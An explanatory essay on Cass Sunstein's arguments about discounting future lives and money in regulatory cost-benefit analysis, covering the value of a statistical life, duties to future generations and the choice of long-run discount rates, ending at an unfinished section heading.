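# Cass Sunstein on Discounting Future Generations and Valuing Catastrophic Losses

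## Why Sunstein says that regulators discount money and not lives

Many government rules cost money now and prevent deaths or illnesses much later. A limit on a carcinogen in drinking water requires water suppliers to install filters this year, but the cancers it prevents would have appeared decades from now. To compare the two, officials have to decide how much a future benefit counts. Economists generally reduce its value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, which they call discounting. Many philosophers and lawyers object that a death in forty years is no smaller a loss than a death today.

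Cass Sunstein is a law professor at Harvard who taught at the University of Chicago when he wrote his main article on the subject. From 2009 to 2012 he headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal agencies' cost-benefit analyses. He and the lawyer Arden Rowell argue that both sides of the debate over discounting have misdescribed the practice, because regulators who discount are discounting money and nobody discounts lives.

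### What a discount rate does

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's gains and costs after putting both in money. Money has a date, because a sum in hand today can earn a return: $100 now is worth more than $100 in twenty years. The discount rate is the yearly percentage that converts the later sum into the earlier one. For a rate r and a delay of n years,

present value = future sum / (1 + r)^n

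Because discounting compounds, the choice of rate is decisive over long periods. In *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, Sunstein and Rowell (2007) consider an agency that values a life at $8 million. At a rate of 10 percent, saving a life 100 years from now justifies spending only $581 today. At 3 percent the figure is about $416,000, some 700 times as much, and with no discounting it is the full $8 million. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommended 10 percent in the 1980s, and by 2007 it was asking agencies to report their results at both 3 and 7 percent.

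Shorter delays matter too. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (2007), the economist Kip Viscusi, who defends discounting, calculates that at 3 percent a benefit keeps 55 percent of its weight after twenty years and 23 percent after fifty. Twenty years may well be the gap between exposure and disease for some cancers.

Defenders of discounting have often argued that refusing to discount leads to absurd conclusions. Viscusi supposes a programme that saves 33 lives this year for $100 million. If the government invests the money at 3 percent and waits a year, it has $103 million, enough to save 34. A regulator who gives next year's lives full weight should therefore wait, and should wait again next year for the same reason. Sunstein and Rowell accept that refusing to discount creates this paradox, but they think the case for discounting doesn't depend on it. Their own argument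 starts with where a figure such as $8 million comes from.

### What the value of a statistical life measures

Agencies get the figure from willingness to pay, the most that people would pay to gain a benefit or remove a risk. The main evidence comes from the labour market, where dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones. The rest comes from contingent-valuation studies, which are surveys that ask people what they would pay for a little more safety. If people will pay $600 on average to remove a 1/10,000 risk of death, dividing the payment by the risk gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million, which is what 10,000 such people would together pay to prevent the one death expected among them.

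In The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, Sunstein writes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was then using a figure of $6.1 million per life, which came from studies of American workers. Those workers were paid about $61 more a year when they faced a yearly accident risk of 1/100,000.

According to Sunstein and Rowell, these studies find, accurately stated, that people value the removal of a 1/10,000 risk at $600, or of a 1/100,000 risk at $60. Nobody in the studies put a price on a life or named a sum for which they would accept certain death, and the figures can't be used to derive one. The rest of Sunstein and Rowell's argument depends on this point. When an agency values a rule's benefits, it arrives at the amount of money people would pay for a small gain in safety, and it can discount that amount without ranking one death below another.

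Sunstein relies on willingness to pay because he thinks people should not have to buy protection they do not want. This reason is strongest in what Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, calls "Easy Cases", where the people who benefit from a rule must also pay for it. A person who would pay at most $20 to remove a risk is worse off under a rule that removes it and charges them $60.

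For the same reason, he opposed using one figure for everybody. In *Valuing Life* (2004) he called the uniform VSL "a serious mistake" and argued that the figure should vary across risks and, more controversially, across individuals. In *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004) he urged agencies to count the years of life that a rule saves, which lowers the calculated benefits of protecting the elderly and raises those of protecting children. Varying the figure across individuals has the uncomfortable consequence that poor people get a lower one, because they can pay less. Sunstein conceded in 2004 that his argument against forcing people to buy protection they don't want is weaker when somebody else pays, so the right VSL for poor people may then be higher than the market evidence suggests.

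He returned to the matter in his book *Climate Justice* (2025), asking whether a uniform VSL is good for the poor. According to Ziaja's (2026) summary in *Of Climate Justice and Magical Realism*, his answer depends on who bears the cost. For a subsidy, a worldwide average VSL does the most for welfare. For a regulation, a uniform VSL helps poor people if they do not pay all or most of the cost, but a VSL tied to wealth is better for them if they do. These disputes are about the size of the VSL, which is a dollar amount in every case.

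### The Last Generation

To set aside duties to people not yet born, Sunstein and Rowell imagine a Last Generation, a population now living that will have no successors. Some of the risks these people face will harm them soon. Others will cause latent harms, which appear years after a person was exposed. Their government could value a latent harm by what people would pay today to avoid it or by what they will pay later, and the two approaches require different calculations.

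At a VSL of $8 million, people are willing to pay $80 today to eliminate a 1/100,000 risk of dying now. They will almost surely pay less today to eliminate an equal risk that cannot kill them for twenty years, since nearly everyone would rather face a danger later. A survey could ask them how much less. Suppose they discount the later risk by 2 percent a year and would therefore pay about $54. The agency should use that figure, because discounting it by a further 3 percent a year, to about $30, would count the delay twice. The government thus uses the discount rate that people already apply to their own futures instead of choosing one itself.

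Some evidence supports the 2 percent in this illustration. Viscusi and Moore (1990), in *Discounting environmental health risks*, used the pay workers accept for dangerous jobs to estimate how much they discount later years of life. A young worker killed in an accident loses more future years than an old one, so the two economists could infer the discount rate from how wages respond to the number of years at stake. They found a real rate, after inflation, of about 2 percent, in line with financial markets at the time. The measure is indirect, because it is based on the risk of an accident this year rather than a cancer that will appear in twenty years, but it suggests that ordinary people neither ignore the future nor treat it as equal to the present.

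People may also be short-sighted about their own health. Sunstein and Rowell accept that if people discount the future so steeply that they treat it as worth very little, officials might refuse to use the resulting figures. They regard this as a familiar problem with willingness to pay, one that affects retirement savings as much as cancer. That seems right, but it weakens their argument somewhat. An official who corrects people's figures for short-sightedness has to decide what rate a sensible person would use, so the government is still choosing a rate.

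If the agency wants to know future willingness to pay, it has to forecast what people will pay in, for example, twenty years to remove a risk they will face then, such as arsenic in their drinking water. The forecast should rise with income, because richer people pay more for safety. Sunstein and Rowell suppose that a VSL of $8 million today becomes $10 million in twenty years. Removing a 1/100,000 risk would then be worth $100 per person. The agency discounts this $100 because it is money that people will have in twenty years, like the money they will spend on refrigerators or films. Its present value is about $55 at a 3 percent discount rate and about $26 at 7 percent.

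The income adjustment does more work than it seems to. If the VSL grows at a yearly rate g while the agency discounts at r, a risk reduction n years away has the value of the same reduction today multiplied by

((1 + g) / (1 + r))^n

Growth from $8 million to $10 million over twenty years is about 1.1 percent a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, a risk reduction twenty years from now is therefore worth 69 percent of the same reduction today. An agency that ignored rising incomes would have put it at 55 percent. If the growth rate equaled the discount rate, discounting would make no difference. Ben Trachtenberg, a later critic of discounting lives, argues that health costs rise faster than other prices and that lives in rich countries improve over time. Both claims, if true, are reasons to put a larger sum into the formula, but Sunstein and Rowell can accept them and still discount.

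### Revesz and the arsenic rule

The most influential treatment in the legal literature is *Environmental regulation, cost-benefit analysis, and the discounting of human lives* (1999), by Richard Revesz of New York University. It starts from the two usual reasons for discounting money: money can grow, and people have a pure time preference, meaning that they value a benefit less merely because it comes later. Revesz argues that the first reason does not apply to human life. A person can invest $100 at 3.5 percent and have about $200 in twenty years, but cannot invest a year of life and get two back. Time preference does apply, since people would rather be ill later than sooner, so Revesz accepts some discount for latent harms. But he sees no reason why it should be as large as the market rate of return, and concludes that agencies that use a market rate are probably undervaluing health. Sunstein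 and Rowell point out that if he is right, a number of regulations that now fail a cost-benefit test would pass it.

OMB answered this kind of argument by saying that although lives cannot be put in a bank, the money for saving them can. This is an argument from opportunity cost, which is what the same money would have earned in its best alternative use. Sunstein and Rowell think neither side's argument is needed. If regulators are discounting the $100 that somebody will pay to be a little safer, it doesn't matter whether a life resembles a bank deposit.

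Revesz hardly differs from Sunstein and Rowell on present willingness to pay. He wants latent harms discounted at whatever rate people apply to their own health, and they want the agency to use the sum people offer, which already reflects that rate. All three would agree that an agency undervalues the benefit if it takes the $80 for an immediate risk and discounts it at 7 percent for twenty years, to about $21, when people would in fact pay $54. They disagree only about future willingness to pay, where Sunstein and Rowell apply the ordinary rate for money and a special rate for health would not be needed.

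Revesz also insists that latent harms differ in kind from harms to future generations. A latent harm involves a trade between two parts of one person's life, and that person can have a view about it, whereas a harm to a future generation involves a trade between different people. Sunstein and Rowell agree, which is why they invented the Last Generation, and they treat what the living owe to future generations as a separate question.

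The EPA had to decide whether to discount future deaths when it set its 2001 limit on arsenic in drinking water. Arsenic can cause cancer decades after exposure, and the agency's Science Advisory Board recommended that the main analysis take account of the delay. The EPA declined, saying it had no sound evidence of how long the delay was. Its main analysis counted a death from arsenic decades later the same as a death today, and discounted estimates appeared only in a sensitivity analysis, which shows how results change under other assumptions.

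By Revesz's reasoning, that was a mistake and perhaps arbitrary. Sunstein and Rowell's argument leads to the same conclusion, because people would pay less to avoid the later risk. With a delay of twenty years and a rate of 3 percent, the EPA's $6.1 million per death would fall to about $3.4 million. In a side calculation, the agency also raised the $6.1 million to $6.7 million to account for income growth, and that figure would fall to $3.7 million. Uncertainty about the delay was a reason to try several lengths rather than assume zero in the main analysis, since nobody believed the delay was zero.

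### Ackerman and Heinzerling

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling object more deeply to discounting. In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), they wrote that it looks like "a fancy justification for foisting our problems off" on those who come later. They pointed out that at a 5 percent discount rate, a disaster that kills a billion people 500 years from now counts for less than a single death today. This is correct, because discounting at that rate for 500 years divides a future sum by about 39 billion.

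Sunstein and Rowell reply by dividing the complaint into two cases. The billion people are not yet born, so their case concerns the duties of one generation to another, which the Last Generation argument was not meant to settle. Among people now living, a person who offers less money to avoid a later risk is making a choice about their own life, not imposing anything on a successor.

Ackerman and Heinzerling also object to putting any money value on risks to life, since lives are not money. Sunstein and Rowell answer that this is an objection to pricing, not to discounting, and that discounting generally follows once any price is in place. That is logically sound, but their conclusion that regulators discount only money then depends on willingness to pay being a fair measure of what a rule does for people. Critics who reject that measure still have their objection, even if regulators apply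 the measure consistently.

They answer several narrower objections the same way. Workers who accept $60 for a 1/100,000 risk may be ill-informed or have little choice, and the right premium may be $100 or $200. The agency should then discount the larger sum. If medicine may learn to prevent a disease before it would strike, the agency should forecast fewer cases and leave the discount rate unchanged. Perhaps citizens should decide the worth of an endangered species by public deliberation rather than by adding up what each would pay. Their decision will still commit some amount of money at a particular date, whether or not they state the amount openly.

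### When does the risk reduction occur?

All of this assumes that the agency knows which kind of figure it has. A figure for present willingness to pay is useful only if people had a particular delay in mind when they gave it. A figure that the agency plans to project forward and then discount must refer to a risk that is immediate at the time of payment. In 2007 Sunstein and Rowell remarked that regulators did not appear to have distinguished between the two, and warned that wage studies might be too "noisy" to show how people value later risks.

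In her own follow-up, *The Cost of Time* (2010), Rowell found that the valuation studies agencies rely on do not specify when the risk reduction occurs, which complicates her joint argument with Sunstein. A job can expose a worker to a fall tomorrow and to lung disease in twenty years, and a premium of $60 does not show how much the worker is paid for each risk.

Suppose that a $60 figure comes from workers who were thinking, on average, of a harm ten years away, and who discount at 3 percent. They would pay about $81 to remove the same risk if it were immediate, and the VSL for an immediate death would be $8.1 million, not $6 million. An agency that treats the $60 as the value of removing an immediate risk, and discounts it for a cancer twenty years off, will enter $33 instead of about $45. This is the double discounting that Sunstein and Rowell warned against, and the agency cannot detect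 it because the study does not record what date the workers had in mind. The agency also undervalues rules against immediate dangers, since it uses $60 when people would pay $81.

This problem does not undermine the claim that regulators discount money, which does not depend on the quality of any survey. It is a bigger problem for the practical advice. Sunstein and Rowell had told agencies either to use the sum people offer today without discounting it, or to forecast a later sum and discount that. An agency cannot tell which instruction applies if its figure does not specify when the danger would arrive. It needs new studies that specify the year, much like the survey Sunstein and Rowell proposed in 2007, which covered risks that would occur in five, ten, fifteen and twenty years.

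## Duties to future generations as a separate question from discounting

Researchers can ask living people what they would pay to avoid a cancer in twenty years, but they can't ask people who are not yet born, who are most affected by a rule on greenhouse gases or nuclear waste. Sunstein and Rowell think that what we owe these people is a separate question from whether to discount. Many writers treat the two as one and decide how much future people count by choosing a discount rate. The Cato Institute, in an article from the winter of 2025–26, calls the rate for far-off climate damage "a purely ethical choice" about how much we value later generations. Sunstein and Rowell's second claim in their 2007 article is that a government relying on discounted cost-benefit analysis can seriously wrong future generations, but that refusing to discount is a poor remedy. They want governments to work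 out directly what they owe to future people.

Surveys of living people don't settle what we owe future generations, because the answers depend on the wording, and Sunstein and Rowell see no reason why one generation's preferences should determine another's rights. Maureen Cropper and colleagues found in 1993 that people were indifferent between saving one life today and 45 lives in a century, which implies a discount rate of nearly 4 percent. But Shane Frederick found in 2003 that most people think a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years are equally bad. Pure time preference doesn't settle the question either. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), from the same symposium as Sunstein and Rowell's paper, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that he may be impatient for a steak dinner, but points out that our unborn great-great-grandchildren are not waiting.

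### Methuselah, Paretoville and Cleanville

Sunstein and Rowell develop their claim through five cases. One is Methuselah, a society of one person who lives for centuries and faces a series of nonfatal health risks. He would pay $30,000 to remove each 1/100 risk of a serious illness. If one of these risks is twenty years away, he can put about $16,600 in an account at 3 percent and have the $30,000 by then. Discounting suits him because the same person saves the money, owns the account and gets the protection. Sunstein and Rowell assume that the young Methuselah looks after his older self properly, though one might doubt this.

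In the imaginary town of Paretoville, all residents have the same income and tastes, and each would pay at most $50 to remove a 1/100,000 risk. The mayor therefore rejects any measure that costs more than $50 per person. The town is named after the Pareto standard, under which a change is acceptable if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. No resident has a complaint, because the people who bear the risk also keep the money that removing it would have cost. The mayor can discount future risks for the same reason.

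In the hypothetical state of Kaldorhicksiana, the town of Dirtyville benefits from pollution that puts the town of Cleanville at risk. The pollution is worth $60 to each of Dirtyville's 100,000 residents. It imposes a 1/100,000 risk on each of Cleanville's 100,000 residents, who would pay $50 apiece to be rid of it. The $6 million gain exceeds the $5 million loss, so the pollution passes a cost-benefit test, and Cleanville gets nothing. The state is named after the Kaldor-Hicks standard, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The pollution may also do more harm than good. If Cleanville is poor, its residents may offer only $50 because they have little money, even though the risk matters a great deal to them. All of this happens in the present, so the unfairness cannot come from discounting.

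### Presentville and Futureville

Presentville also gains $6 million from pollution, or $60 for each of its 100,000 residents, but the pollution harms nobody now alive. A century later, when the town has grown into Futureville, the pollution exposes its one million residents to a 1/10,000 risk of death. About 100 of them can be expected to die, a loss of $800 million at $8 million a life.

At a discount rate of 7 percent, each of these lives is worth about $9,220 today. Sunstein and Rowell give $581, but that is the value at 10 percent, as they correctly state earlier in their article. The figures below for 2, 3, 5 and 7 percent are this report's own calculations from the present-value formula.

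| Discount rate | One life today | 100 lives today | Compared with the $6 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $581 | $58,100 | Pollution passes |
| 7 percent | $9,220 | $922,000 | Pollution passes |
| 5 percent | $60,800 | $6.1 million | Roughly breaks even |
| 3 percent | $416,000 | $42 million | Pollution fails |
| 2 percent | $1.1 million | $110 million | Pollution fails |
| None | $8 million | $800 million | Pollution fails |

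The slip doesn't affect their conclusion, because the pollution still passes easily at 7 percent. But it fails at rates below about 5 percent, which is midway between the two rates the White House was then recommending. If rising incomes increased the VSL by 1.1 percent a year, as in the earlier example of the Last Generation, the VSL would reach about $24 million in a century, and the pollution would fail at any rate below about 6.2 percent.

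If Methuselah faced these figures, he would have no reason to object to a high rate. At 7 percent he could set aside $922,000, spend the other $5 million and have $800 million in a century. Presentville could do the same for Futureville, but the calculation doesn't require it to. If its residents spend the whole $6 million on themselves, 100 people die and Futureville receives nothing. The analogy with one long-lived investor fails here because Presentville holds the money that Futureville will need.

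Climate change, the fifth case, combines this delay with the inequality between Dirtyville and Cleanville. Sunstein and Rowell expect the main victims to include poor people in India and Africa. Discounting their losses does not help them, because nobody plans to invest the discounted sum for their benefit. Discounted analysis can still support protecting future generations, and it justified very strong measures against ozone depletion. Later generations will probably be richer, and Sunstein and Rowell accept that it could be perverse for poorer people today to subsidise them. But they do not think this excuses killing. For example, a community's poverty would hardly justify an activity that earned it $6 million but killed 100 people in a rich community.

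### Bargains and compensation

Dexter Samida and David Weisbach, two other contributors to the symposium, defended discounting. They argued that if a project to protect future people is not worth its cost after discounting, the present generation can invest the money elsewhere and use part of the proceeds to compensate those people. If the two towns could make such a deal, Presentville would go on polluting and leave Futureville enough money to be better off overall.

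Sunstein and Rowell reply that nobody can say where such a negotiation would start. Presentville's residents are in effect dictators, who could use up every resource or decide to have no children. If they may threaten Futureville with never existing, Futureville will have to accept almost anything. If they may not, its people must already have some entitlement, and only a theory of what the living owe to posterity can determine what it is, so the imagined bargain adds nothing to the answer.

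The idea of compensation has the same weakness. It would be absurd to require payment for each separate risk. Suppose a measure imposes a 1/100,000 risk on 10 million future people but removes a 1/1,000 risk from 800 million, including those same 10 million. It causes about 100 deaths and prevents about 800,000. Compensation must cover the whole package of risks and benefits, and somebody has to choose a baseline for comparison, such as a world of extreme poverty and climate catastrophe, or one in which these people never exist. The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed that each generation should leave the environment no worse than it is today. Sunstein and Rowell doubt this too, because they see no clear reason to forbid sacrificing a remote island if that gave later people longer and healthier lives.

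Douglas Kysar (2007), in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, a reply to the symposium papers, thinks this treats natural resources as too easily replaceable. Keeping living coral reefs for posterity, for example, seems to require drastic changes in how people now farm, travel and use energy, and a larger stock of capital would not bring the reefs back. His more damaging objection is that the people who die are not the people who are compensated. Defenders of discounting say that "future generations" bear the deaths and receive the compensation, as though they were one person, but in Presentville's case 100 people die and the others inherit the money. Kysar argues that, taken to the limit, this reasoning could approve a policy that wiped out humanity while the compensation went on earning interest with no one left to collect it. This objection applies even if Presentville does invest the money.

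### Foreign aid or tort

The economist Thomas Schelling took a different view of climate policy, calling the reduction of greenhouse gases "a foreign aid program". Most of the people it protects will live in other countries, many decades from now. Citizens of rich countries sacrifice little for poor people alive today, so he thought it odd to expect them to sacrifice much for those people's descendants, who will probably be less poor. If Schelling is right, emission cuts have to be weighed against other uses of an aid budget, and helping today's poor may well do more good.

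Sunstein and Rowell answer that Futureville differs from an ordinary foreign country because many of its people are Presentville's own descendants and Presentville caused the danger they face. Aid relieves a hardship that the giver did not create, but someone who knowingly endangers others may have committed a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Sunstein and Rowell imagine that people alive today plant a bomb that will explode in two centuries. Nobody would call removing the bomb foreign aid. Polluters rarely intend to hurt anyone, but Sunstein and Rowell think the general principles of tort law still apply if the harm is foreseeable.

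The reply shows that "aid" is the wrong word, so Schelling's observation about how little people give to strangers has less force, since we don't usually excuse people from paying for damage because they are ungenerous. The reply doesn't show how far emissions should fall, because much of tort law depends on whether a person took reasonable precautions, and judging that again means weighing costs against risks. Schelling's point about wealth is also weaker than it looks. In *Climate Change and Future Generations* (2011), Revesz and Shahabian argue that the rich countries paying for most of the cuts are probably wealthier now than the poor countries that benefit will be later.

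### Choosing without knowing one's generation

Sunstein and Rowell turn to the philosopher John Rawls for a more general account of what the living owe future generations. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts about their own position, including their generation. He thought they would adopt a just savings principle, under which each generation must save enough to establish and preserve just institutions and equal liberties, with particular attention to each generation's worst-off people. In a later version, people must choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

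Under this principle, a government may not refuse to cut greenhouse gas emissions if the worst-off people of a later generation would then suffer far greater hardship than the worst-off today. But it need not make the cuts if the cost would fall on poor people now who are worse off than any later group would be even without them. The principle can require less than full compensation, because later generations might have just institutions without being compensated for every risk.

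Welfarists judge policies only by how well people's lives go. Rawls was not a welfarist, but Sunstein and Rowell adapt his veil of ignorance for welfarists by adding intergenerational neutrality, the principle that people count equally whenever they are born. On this approach, a project wrongs future generations if it reduces total welfare when everyone's interests are weighted equally. Sunstein and Rowell leave open whether to maximise total or average welfare, a choice that matters greatly if a policy affects how many people will exist.

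The Presentville example shows how the veil would work when the populations are fixed. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 1.1 million people involved has one chance in 11 of gaining $60 and ten chances in 11 of facing a 1/10,000 risk of death, valued at $800 using a VSL of $8 million. They would forbid the pollution. If Presentville had to invest its whole gain for Futureville at 7 percent, each Futureville resident would get about $5,200, and the same person might well accept the risk. At 3 percent, each would get only about $115, which is not enough. Sunstein and Rowell say that people behind the veil would often choose discounting because it helps later generations too. This seems right only if someone actually makes the investment and the return is high enough.

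### Does refusing to discount hurt posterity?

Their claim that a zero rate can harm the people it is meant to help rests partly on the paradox of postponement, which Viscusi's example illustrated with a one-year delay. Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, showed that the paradox arises for any programme when a government discounts costs but not the lives it saves. The gain from waiting grows with the delay. If saving a life costs the same every year, the money that saves one life now could be invested at 5 percent and save about 11 in fifty years.

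The result holds only if the ability to save lives does not decline too quickly. If the cost of saving a life rises by 3 percent a year, waiting fifty years saves between two and three lives instead of 11. If it rises by more than 5 percent a year, waiting saves fewer lives than acting now. Sunstein and Rowell note that Revesz answered Keeler and Cretin on these grounds, arguing that a neglected environmental problem may become much worse or irreversible. No amount of later spending can bring back an extinct species, for example. Ackerman and Heinzerling replied instead that voters would never tolerate so many deaths in the meantime. That is probably true, but Sunstein and Rowell are right that it doesn't remove the logical problem.

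A more serious difficulty is that the paradox depends on somebody investing the money and later spending it on saving lives. Sunstein and Rowell reject that assumption when defenders of discounting make it, because Presentville might consume its gains instead. They therefore cannot rely on it when they argue that a zero rate would hurt the future.

They also argue that refusing to discount could impoverish the present generation and so leave less for later ones. Whether it does depends on what the present generation gives up. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1992 that when people consume a benefit instead of reinvesting it, receiving it later may involve no opportunity cost. When Presentville's residents give up $60 to stop polluting, Futureville loses nothing if they would have spent the money on restaurant meals, but it may lose a good deal if they would have spent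 it on schools or medical research.

The weaker claim, that a zero rate is a crude remedy, is easier to defend. Suppose the pollution would cause one death in a century instead of 100 deaths. Without discounting, Presentville must give up its $6 million to avoid a loss of $8 million. But $6 million invested at 3 percent would become about $115 million, and Futureville could probably save several lives with that. Using a zero rate rules out this investment, and using a high rate allows the pollution, whether or not Presentville would make the investment.

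### Kysar's doubts and the proposed fund

Kysar agrees that governments must face their duties to future generations directly, but he doubts that they can keep those duties separate from cost-benefit analysis. The market interest rate depends partly on how much oil, soil and fresh water people conserve, so using that rate to decide how much to conserve is circular. Some economists at the symposium thought the effect was negligible for local decisions, such as whether to protect a single fishery. Kysar replied that a series of local collapses had produced a crisis in the world's oceans.

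Kysar also worries about how officials will use the results. A cost-benefit analysis appears to have counted everything, so any later adjustment for fairness looks like a sacrifice of welfare. He would ask, before any such analysis, whether future people are entitled to a minimum of climate stability and freedom from catastrophic harm. Sunstein and Rowell say that planners should not decide such matters by discounted analysis alone, but they offer no procedure that would make officials look beyond it. They also want courts to defer to agencies except in extreme cases, such as when an agency ignores everyone living after 2050.

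Sunstein and Rowell suggest creating a separate fund for the people most at risk from climate change, alongside cuts in emissions. The fund could pay for further cuts, new technology and adaptation to a hotter climate. It would supply the investment that is missing in Presentville, but they do not say how large it should be or how deep the cuts should go. Presentville would need to put about $42 million into the fund today for it to reach $800 million in a century at 3 percent. That $42 million is seven times what the pollution earns, so the town would do better to stop polluting.

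Even a large enough fund might not last, since any government in the next hundred years could spend it. Kysar thinks some other gifts are safer, such as Chicago's lakefront, which the city's early planners marked as public ground "to remain forever open". He believes this has made later generations less willing to build on it. A fund also cannot compensate anyone whom climate change has already killed. Sunstein and Rowell concede that help with adaptation might be inadequate, in which case they would prefer aggressive prevention.

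## Which discount rate to use over a century or more

Sunstein and Rowell tell agencies to discount money at the ordinary rate, but in 2007 they declined to specify it. They said only that OMB's 7 percent "seems badly outmoded", because it was far above the return on low-risk investments. Agencies had no settled practice. The EPA, for example, had used 10 percent for locomotive emissions, 7 percent for drinking water and 3 percent for lead paint.

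Sunstein took up the question with David Weisbach, who had defended discounting at the 2007 symposium. In *Climate Change and Discounting the Future*, Weisbach and Sunstein (2009) tried to settle a dispute between two economists. Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, used a low discount rate and called for urgent cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus of Yale used a higher rate and recommended a slower start.

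### Positivists and ethicists

Weisbach and Sunstein call the two camps positivists and ethicists. Positivists take the rate from the market, by looking at what investments actually earn. Ethicists derive it from moral principles about how to treat people who live at different times. Both usually write the rate with a formula that goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = η × g + ρ

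Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and ρ is pure time preference. η measures inequality aversion, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. To someone with twice the income, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. The first term reduces future benefits because later people will probably be richer, and the second reduces them merely because they come later.

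| | η | g | ρ | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 2 | 2% | 1.5% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The two values differ by a factor of about 53. Ramsey thought any positive ρ "ethically indefensible", and Stern nearly agrees, using 0.1 percent to allow for the chance that humanity will die out before the benefit arrives. Nordhaus chooses his inputs so that the result matches observed returns. Pure time preference explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates. Most of the gap comes from inequality aversion and growth, so two people who agreed that all generations count equally could still disagree widely about the rate.

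Sunstein and Rowell pointed out in 2007 that the positivist approach needs a moral argument. A market return is a fact about investments, and that fact alone doesn't establish that a government ought to use it as its discount rate.

### Ethics for the legacy, markets for the projects

Weisbach and Sunstein argue that each camp's approach applies to a different question. Ethics determines how much the living should leave to later generations, while market returns determine which investments should make up that legacy, because a government that picks poor investments leaves less for the same sacrifice.

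They illustrate this with a saver choosing between a project that returns 10 percent in total over two years and a bank account that pays 6 percent a year. After two years, $100 would become $110 in the project and $112.36 in the bank, so the bank is better however much the saver cares about the future. The same reasoning applies over a century. Suppose that spending $1 million on emission cuts would prevent $19 million of damage in 100 years, a return of 3 percent a year. If other investments return 5.5 percent a year, $91,000 invested today would also grow to $19 million. An ethicist who believes we owe posterity $19 million should want the cheaper way of providing it. Someone willing to give up the whole $1 million could invest it and leave posterity $211 million.

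An ethical case for a low rate therefore supports saving more in total, but it doesn't justify choosing a project that returns 3 percent over one that returns 5.5 percent. Sunstein still holds this view in *Climate Justice*. The review *Of Climate Justice and Magical Realism* quotes him as writing there that discounting is "not a reason for failing to discharge our obligations to the future."

This argument applies the 2007 distinction between duties and discounting to the choice of rate, and its arithmetic is hard to fault. Its practical value depends on the market return and on whether the alternative investment would reach the people the emission cuts would have protected.

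### When nobody knows the future rate

No market shows what investments will earn in the 2090s. When the rate is uncertain, the correct method is to average the present values that the plausible rates produce, not the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate for the next fifty years is equally likely to be 10 percent or 2 percent. At 10 percent, $1 million in fifty years is worth about $8,500 today, and at 2 percent it is worth about $371,500, so its expected present value is about $190,000. A single rate of about 3.4 percent gives the same value. The average of the two rates, 6 percent, gives only about $54,000.

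| Delay | Value of $1 million at 10% | Value at 2% | Expected value | Implied single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $8,500 | $371,500 | $190,000 | 3.4% |
| 100 years | $73 | $138,000 | $69,000 | 2.7% |
| 200 years | Less than 1 cent | $19,000 | $9,500 | 2.4% |

The implied rate falls with time because the high-rate case soon contributes almost nothing to the average. After a century, nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility that the rate is 2 percent. In the 1990s, the economist Martin Weitzman concluded that the far future should be discounted at the lowest rate that might turn out to be right. Sunstein accepts this in *Climate Justice*, where he recommends a rate "near the very lowest expected rate of return over the long run" and calls ignoring the point a serious mistake.

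The argument assumes that a low rate, if it comes, stays low. If the rate were instead set randomly at 10 or 2 percent each year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the implied rate would stay just under 6 percent at every horizon. Weitzman's assumption is more realistic because real interest rates drift up or down for decades at a time.

Christian Gollier, another economist, raised a subtler problem in 2004. One can ask what a sum invested now will become in fifty years, instead of what $1 million in fifty years is worth now. At 10 percent the sum grows 117-fold and at 2 percent less than threefold. The average is 60-fold, which corresponds to a rate of about 8.5 percent. Calculated this way, the rate rises with time. The puzzle matters for Sunstein because his alternative to a climate project is investing in the market. Gollier and Weitzman resolved it in 2010 by taking account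 of how much people will need the money. Returns are likely to be low when the economy has done badly, and an extra dollar is then worth more. With outcomes weighted for this, both calculations gave a rate that declines towards the lowest possible one.

### Which market return?

The economist John Quiggin read a draft of Weisbach and Sunstein's article and objected to their figure for the market rate of return. In the blog post *Discounting Sunstein* (2008), he accepts that an investment returning 5.5 percent is better than one returning 1.4 percent, but denies that this was the choice. Ten-year US Treasury bonds paid 3.84 percent that week. With inflation at 2.5 percent, the real return was 1.34 percent, almost exactly the rate that Stern had derived from ethics. If that is the market rate, ethicists and positivists have no reason to disagree about which rate to use.

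The 5.5 percent is roughly the average return on all capital, including company shares, which pay more partly because they are risky. Shares tend to lose value in recessions, when their owners most need money. An emission cut should be discounted at the same high rate only if its benefits also come mainly in good times. Quiggin thinks it is more likely to work like insurance, with the largest benefits if climate change turns out badly and people are poorer. He complains that Weisbach and Sunstein did not mention this problem. Sunstein's earlier work supports Quiggin's view, since he and Rowell criticised the 7 percent rate in 2007 by comparing it with low-risk returns.

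Emission cuts may, however, prevent the largest losses in rich futures, because faster growth produces more emissions and puts more property in harm's way. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) modelled this in *The Climate Beta* and found that the benefits of cutting emissions do tend to rise with consumption over the next century. That would justify a discount rate above the bond rate, but not necessarily 5.5 percent, because economists have long struggled to explain why shares return so much more than bonds.

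Quiggin's point still holds despite the change in interest rates since 2008. OMB (2026) forecasts a 30-year Treasury rate of 4.1 percent before inflation. If inflation runs at 2 percent, the real return is about 2 percent, much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's.

### Carrying money across a century

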